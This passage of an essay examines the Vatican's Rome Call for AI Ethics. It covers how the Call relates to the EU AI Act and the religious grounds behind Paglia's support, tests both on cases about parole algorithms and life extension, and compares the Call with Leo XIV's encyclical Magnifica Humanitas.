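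In extracts from his newspaper article, published as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reported his wider fear that industry was cultivating ethical debate to stall real regulation. The guidelines were therefore open to the same suspicion as the Call's six sentences, even though they were longer and had a checklist and a public consultation.

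In the EU, binding law followed the guidelines, even though industry may have weakened them. The preamble to the AI Act of 2024 recalls the guidelines and their seven principles, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* shows. The Act's rules for high-risk systems also draw on the guidelines, requiring data governance, transparency, human oversight and robustness, all among the guidelines' seven requirements. Some red lines also returned. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, though the Act does not cover military AI.

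The Act is only partly in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the first bans have applied since February 2025 and most other rules since August 2026. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. But a mid-2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. By October the standards bodies had published only one.

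Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. She thinks the rules demand too much and would have preferred real changes to them. For the woman refused a loan, the delay itself is the problem, because the rules for credit scoring, which the Commission gives as an example of a high-risk use, will not apply until December 2027.

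## What is religious in Paglia's case for the Call

The Rome Call shares its weak enforcement and most of its content with secular AI principles. One could argue that nothing in it is religious, since the text never mentions God, cites only the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and sets out six principles that match those of secular bodies.

The point about God is correct. The word "religion" occurs once in the Call, in the list of grounds for discrimination that the Pontifical Academy for Life copied from the Universal Declaration. The point about sources is correct for the citations, but the Call also draws on a source it does not name. It twice refers to our "common and shared home", the second time in quotation marks without a reference. This echoes *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, subtitled "On Care for Our Common Home". Catholics would probably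 recognise the phrase, but readers do not need faith to accept it.

The Call's principles largely match secular ones, as the comparison with the OECD and EU texts showed. The EU guidelines also rest on human dignity, and put it first among the fundamental rights from which they derive their principles, so the Call's emphasis on dignity does not by itself show that it is religious.

The argument therefore holds for the Call's wording. It does not show why Paglia wanted the Call or how he would interpret it, because people can support a secular rule for religious reasons. Religion could still affect the content of the rules, the basis for human dignity, the view of what a human being is, or the choice of whom to bring together.

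### The content of the rules

By Paglia's account, the Call's rules were never meant to be distinctively Catholic. In *Tecnologie digitali ed etica* (2021), an article for an Italian education journal, he described the Call as joint work. Its participants wanted language that everyone could understand, and they found it with the help of human rights. He noted that the six principles were consistent with EU documents, and found it "very interesting" that large American companies could accept them too.

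Two years later Paglia gave a more Catholic account. Piccione (2023), in *Vincenzo Paglia appeals to the need for an ethics of algorithms*, reports a speech to journalists in which Paglia based algorethics on Catholic social teaching and named four of its principles: the dignity of the person, justice, subsidiarity and solidarity. Dignity appears in the Call's principle of impartiality, next to fairness, which is close to justice. Solidarity appears in the part on education. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them well, does not appear.

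Subsidiarity might have changed the Call's rules. In his 2021 article, Paglia called for intermediate bodies that would represent users' ethical concerns at every stage of a technology's development. A borrowers' association, for example, could have a say in what a bank's lending software counts against an applicant before the bank starts using it. The Call has only a general statement that all the needs affected by AI should be represented. Subsidiarity is also a principle of EU law, but it is the clearest case of a provision based on Catholic teaching that the Call left out.

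The idea of algorethics is not religious in itself, and an atheist engineer could practise it in any of the senses described here. Benanti used the word in the title of a 2018 book and contrasted it with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms. *Progress Becomes Development When It Is Governed By Ethical Choices* (Maniscalco, 2020), an interview from a week before the signing, quotes Paglia's image of a cloth with algorithms as the warp and ethics as the weft. People have used the word quite loosely since then. In the Call it means the ethical use of AI, in Paglia's article a new discipline, and in Francis's *Address to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023) ethical reflection on the use of algorithms.

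### The ground of dignity

Religion matters more in explaining why people have dignity. The Call repeats the Universal Declaration's statement that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity, but gives no reason for it. Catholic teaching holds that people have dignity because God created each of them in his own image, so illness, age or failure cannot reduce anyone's worth. Paglia told Maniscalco that he spoke "as a man of supernatural faith". In his view, people can master technology only because God gave them the ability and intelligence.

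Paglia's 2021 article is more guarded. He calls dignity a "transcendent" demand, by which he means that nobody fixes its content in advance and that it must affect how engineers work. Many secular philosophers could accept that. He also thinks human rights depend on some view of the human being, although people with different views can agree on the rights. He sees theology's role in public debate as stopping people from judging everything by how well it functions. That supports including theologians in the debate, but it does not show that dignity makes no sense without God.

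### What a human being is

Paglia argues that machines have no bodies and process only abstract streams of data, while human intelligence depends on desire and bodily experience. He therefore considers the term "artificial intelligence" dangerously ambiguous. He draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that brain and body together make the mind possible. A secular reader can judge this argument on its merits. Better performance by machines would not refute it, because it concerns how machines reach their results.

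The claim about limits is more theological. Paglia writes that theology can help people see limits and passivity as essential to human relationships, and not only as obstacles to remove. He opposes ways of life that aim to eliminate every vulnerability. In the interview with Maniscalco, he took the idea from Genesis, where God forbids Adam and Eve one fruit in the garden. Paglia reads this as a reminder that people have limits, and contrasts it with Prometheus, his example of people who think they are God's equals.

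Paglia also warned Maniscalco that new technologies risked "self-dehumanization". At the Academy's 2019 assembly, the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro predicted that the present generation would be the last organic one. Paglia called the prospect "chilling" in 2020 and told the story again six years later.

### Whom the Call brings together

Paglia also has a religious reason for involving the Church. He told Maniscalco that it is "sinful" for the Church not to get involved when it can. His precedent was the nineteenth century, when industry displaced the peasant economy and the Church felt responsible for entering the world of work with "new Gospel wisdom". He acknowledged that some might see Microsoft's invitation as an attempt to get an endorsement, but he decided to trust the company.

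The same thinking explains the multi-faith signings. According to Piccione, Paglia believes that religions will continue to play a crucial role in putting human beings at the centre of development. The signings are probably the most visible religious contribution to the Call, since neither Microsoft nor the OECD could easily have brought such a group together. They affected who supports the principles but didn't change their content.

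### A prisoner refused parole

Paglia's faith and secular ethics lead to the same conclusion in ordinary cases, such as the loan refused because of an outdated record, so only harder cases can show how they differ.

Suppose a man who has served eight years for armed robbery applies for parole. Software predicts that he is likely to offend again, and the parole board refuses him. The system is accurate and unbiased, and the board explains the result to him. Real systems can be much worse. Kim Daniels of Georgetown University, writing in the same dossier as Tridente's *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), describes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into software that scored prisoners' risk. Black people were more than twice as likely to wrongly receive a high score. Secular principles already condemn that system, so the accurate one is the better test.

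The Call's six principles provide little basis for objecting to the accurate system. The OECD and EU texts would add human oversight, and the EU guidelines would also give the prisoner a way to seek redress. A board member could then override the software, but neither text gives much reason to override a prediction that is probably right.

In March 2023, Francis spoke to the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings between technologists and Church figures. He argued that a person's past behaviour should not be a reason to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change (Holy See Press Office, 2023). The Catholic Sun's *Pope Francis calls for ‘ethical and responsible’ AI development* reports that he was concerned about software that helps to determine sentences from criminal records. Two months earlier, he had told the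 Call's signatories that nobody should entrust a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm.

Paglia's article supports a similar conclusion. He worries that automated systems displace individual judgement, which he considers a basic expression of dignity. On this view, board members who simply follow the score fail to do their job, even when the score is right.

The objection is weak if it is about results. A frightened parole board may be harsher than the software, and a government could set the software to recommend release more often. Mercy can also conflict with impartiality. If the board releases one of two prisoners with identical records, the other may complain of bias, and the Call rules out bias without qualification.

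The objection works better as a demand about procedure, that someone meet the prisoner before refusing him and ask whether he has changed in ways his record does not show. The board could still refuse to release a dangerous man. The demand also has secular support. In *Vinter and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights held that even prisoners serving life sentences must have a prospect of release and a possibility of review. Faith gives Francis a strong reason to hope that the prisoner can change, but a secular judge can justify much the same procedure by appealing to human dignity.

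### A woman who wants to live to 200

Suppose a healthy woman of 70 wants an AI-developed treatment that would let her live to 200. The treatment is safe, she understands it, and she consents.

Secular principles mostly support her. The EU guidelines include respect for her autonomy, and the treatment harms nobody directly. The main worry is that if only rich people could afford the treatment, it would increase the inequalities that the OECD wants AI to reduce and be hard to reconcile with the Call's original principle of inclusion. This objection would no longer apply if the treatment became cheap.

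Galeazzi's April 2026 interview with Paglia in La Stampa, *Sento l’urgenza di un nuovo umanesimo contro Thiel e Musk*, was about Paglia's book on old age, death, resurrection and eternal life. Paglia cited Elon Musk's belief that ageing is a solvable problem and Peter Thiel's refusal to accept that everyone must die. He objected that the Creator has entrusted humanity with the care of creation and of "the generations". He did not explain what caring for the generations means for life extension, but presumably people who try never to die leave less room for those who come after them. A Christian who expects eternal life from God also has reason to see technological immortality as a poor substitute.

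Some of the most striking lines in the interview are not Paglia's own opinions. The historian Aldo Schiavone, for example, predicted that people will increasingly decide when, how and even whether to die. Paglia reported this prediction and warned of serious risks.

Paglia told Galeazzi that technological development should be neither blocked nor left to itself, and that believers and non-believers share responsibility for the ethical reflection it needs. His view gives the woman a reason to refuse the treatment, but it does not clearly give a government a reason to forbid it.

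It is also unclear where he would draw the line. In 2020 he approved of discoveries that heal and warned against those that "compromise and manipulate what is human". A drug that slowed ageing might fall into both groups if it also prevented dementia and heart disease.

There are also secular arguments against endless life. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would eventually become unbearably boring. But his argument depends on how the woman would experience her life, and she might reasonably reply that 200 years would not bore her. Paglia starts from duties to God and to other generations, which the woman would still have however much she enjoyed her life, so religion makes more difference here than it does to parole.

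### Whether leaving out faith weakened the Call

Both cases support the complaint that the Call, by leaving out faith, also left out what the Church could have added. The text contains nothing about mercy or accepting death. It also doesn't explain why people have dignity, so a company can sign it and define the word to suit its business. Paglia saw a similar danger in his 2021 article, where he warned against abstract appeals to dignity and wanted the principles of social teaching interpreted precisely, so that a "business ethics" centred on profit could not exploit them. The Call's six sentences do not provide that precision.

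The best-known reply comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s. UNESCO had asked thinkers from many traditions what those rights were based on while the UN was drafting the Universal Declaration. Maritain recalled that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why. He concluded that people can share practical rules without sharing the beliefs that justify them.

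The Declaration's drafters did the same. Brazil proposed adding that human beings are created in the image of God, but the final text leaves this out. Paglia argues similarly that different worldviews can converge on human rights, and Francis repeated this argument to the signatories in 2023.

Maritain's reply is a good answer to the charge that the Call should have mentioned God. Microsoft, IBM and the FAO would probably not have signed a confession of faith. Even the religious signatories do not share a single belief about why humans have worth. Buddhists, for example, do not ground it in a creator. The woman who was refused a loan needs the bank to correct her record, regardless of its directors' religious beliefs.

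The reply is less convincing for parole and life extension. Maritain accepted that people who agree on a list of rights may still disagree about how to rank them and where one should limit another. Both cases involve that kind of disagreement, over mercy and public safety in parole, and over autonomy and duties to later generations in life extension. The Call could have asked for a human hearing without giving a theological reason, so faith was not the only thing missing. A clearer set of shared rules would have answered part of the complaint.

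### Where *Magnifica Humanitas* goes further

The Church has since published a text that does state its theological grounds. Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, has the authority of papal teaching, which the Call never had. The Jesuit writer Spadaro (2026), in *Magnifica e ferita*, reads the encyclical as a document on algorithms that culminates in "the flesh". He points to section 231, where Leo puts the Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became human, at the centre.

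The greatest practical difference from the Call is in sections 102 to 110, which deal with power. Catholic World Report's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) reports Leo's warning that making AI more moral will not be enough if its morality is "determined by a few". He argues that AI tends to increase the power of those who already have money, expertise and access to data. He calls for shared standards of social justice and treats data as a common good. The Call deals with data mainly as a matter of users' privacy. If data is a common good, it also matters who can use it and who benefits from it.

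Leo's question about who decides the values is awkward for the Call. The Academy wrote it with feedback from Microsoft and IBM, while people who had been denied loans or parole had no comparable role. Religious leaders from many traditions have since signed it, but they accepted principles that others had already written.

Paglia had already raised Leo's concern in a 2021 article, which asked whether large companies, security services and governments would keep advanced data processing for themselves. He also distinguished the power to decide what ethos AI should have from the power to distribute its benefits. On this subject, the encyclical is closer to Paglia's article than to the Call he promoted.

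Leo and Paglia seem further apart on whether AI is only a tool. In section 104 of the encyclical, Leo rejects the idea that AI is morally neutral and holds that its design matters as well as its use. Three months later, in Sky TG24's *Monsignor Paglia* (2026), Paglia said that AI "remains a tool" and that the real problem is how people use it. Taken literally, this conflicts with the encyclical and with his own article, which describes digital devices as "much more than tools" because they shape the world and people's consciences. It is also hard to reconcile with the Call's demand for ethics by design.

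Read more charitably, Paglia may have meant that AI is not a person and that human beings remain responsible for it, which is compatible with caring about design. A lending system built to find the customers who will pay the most in late fees is still a tool, but the bank made a moral choice before anyone used it. Paglia's short remark to a broadcaster is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

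In an essay written shortly before the encyclical appeared, Giovanni Tridente, an Italian writer on the Church and AI, thought the Vatican needed to move beyond algorethics. He credited the Call with bringing the Church into the debate early and giving it a common vocabulary, but judged that this language "is no longer enough" because AI had outgrown the formulas that first described it. He expected Leo to keep algorethics as an initial exploration and to develop a fuller account of the human person.

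On 12 May 2026 Leo created a commission on AI spanning several Vatican departments, initially under the one responsible for human development. Tridente interpreted this as taking AI away from a single institution and its network of advisers, and treating it as a matter of work, peace and inequality as well as bioethics.

His judgement about the language is persuasive, since the Call's six principles offer little help with concentrated power. But algorethics is still useful, because even if a community decides fairly what it wants from a parole system, engineers have to build that decision into the software. The Vatican also still works with technology companies. The speakers announced for the encyclical's presentation included Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.
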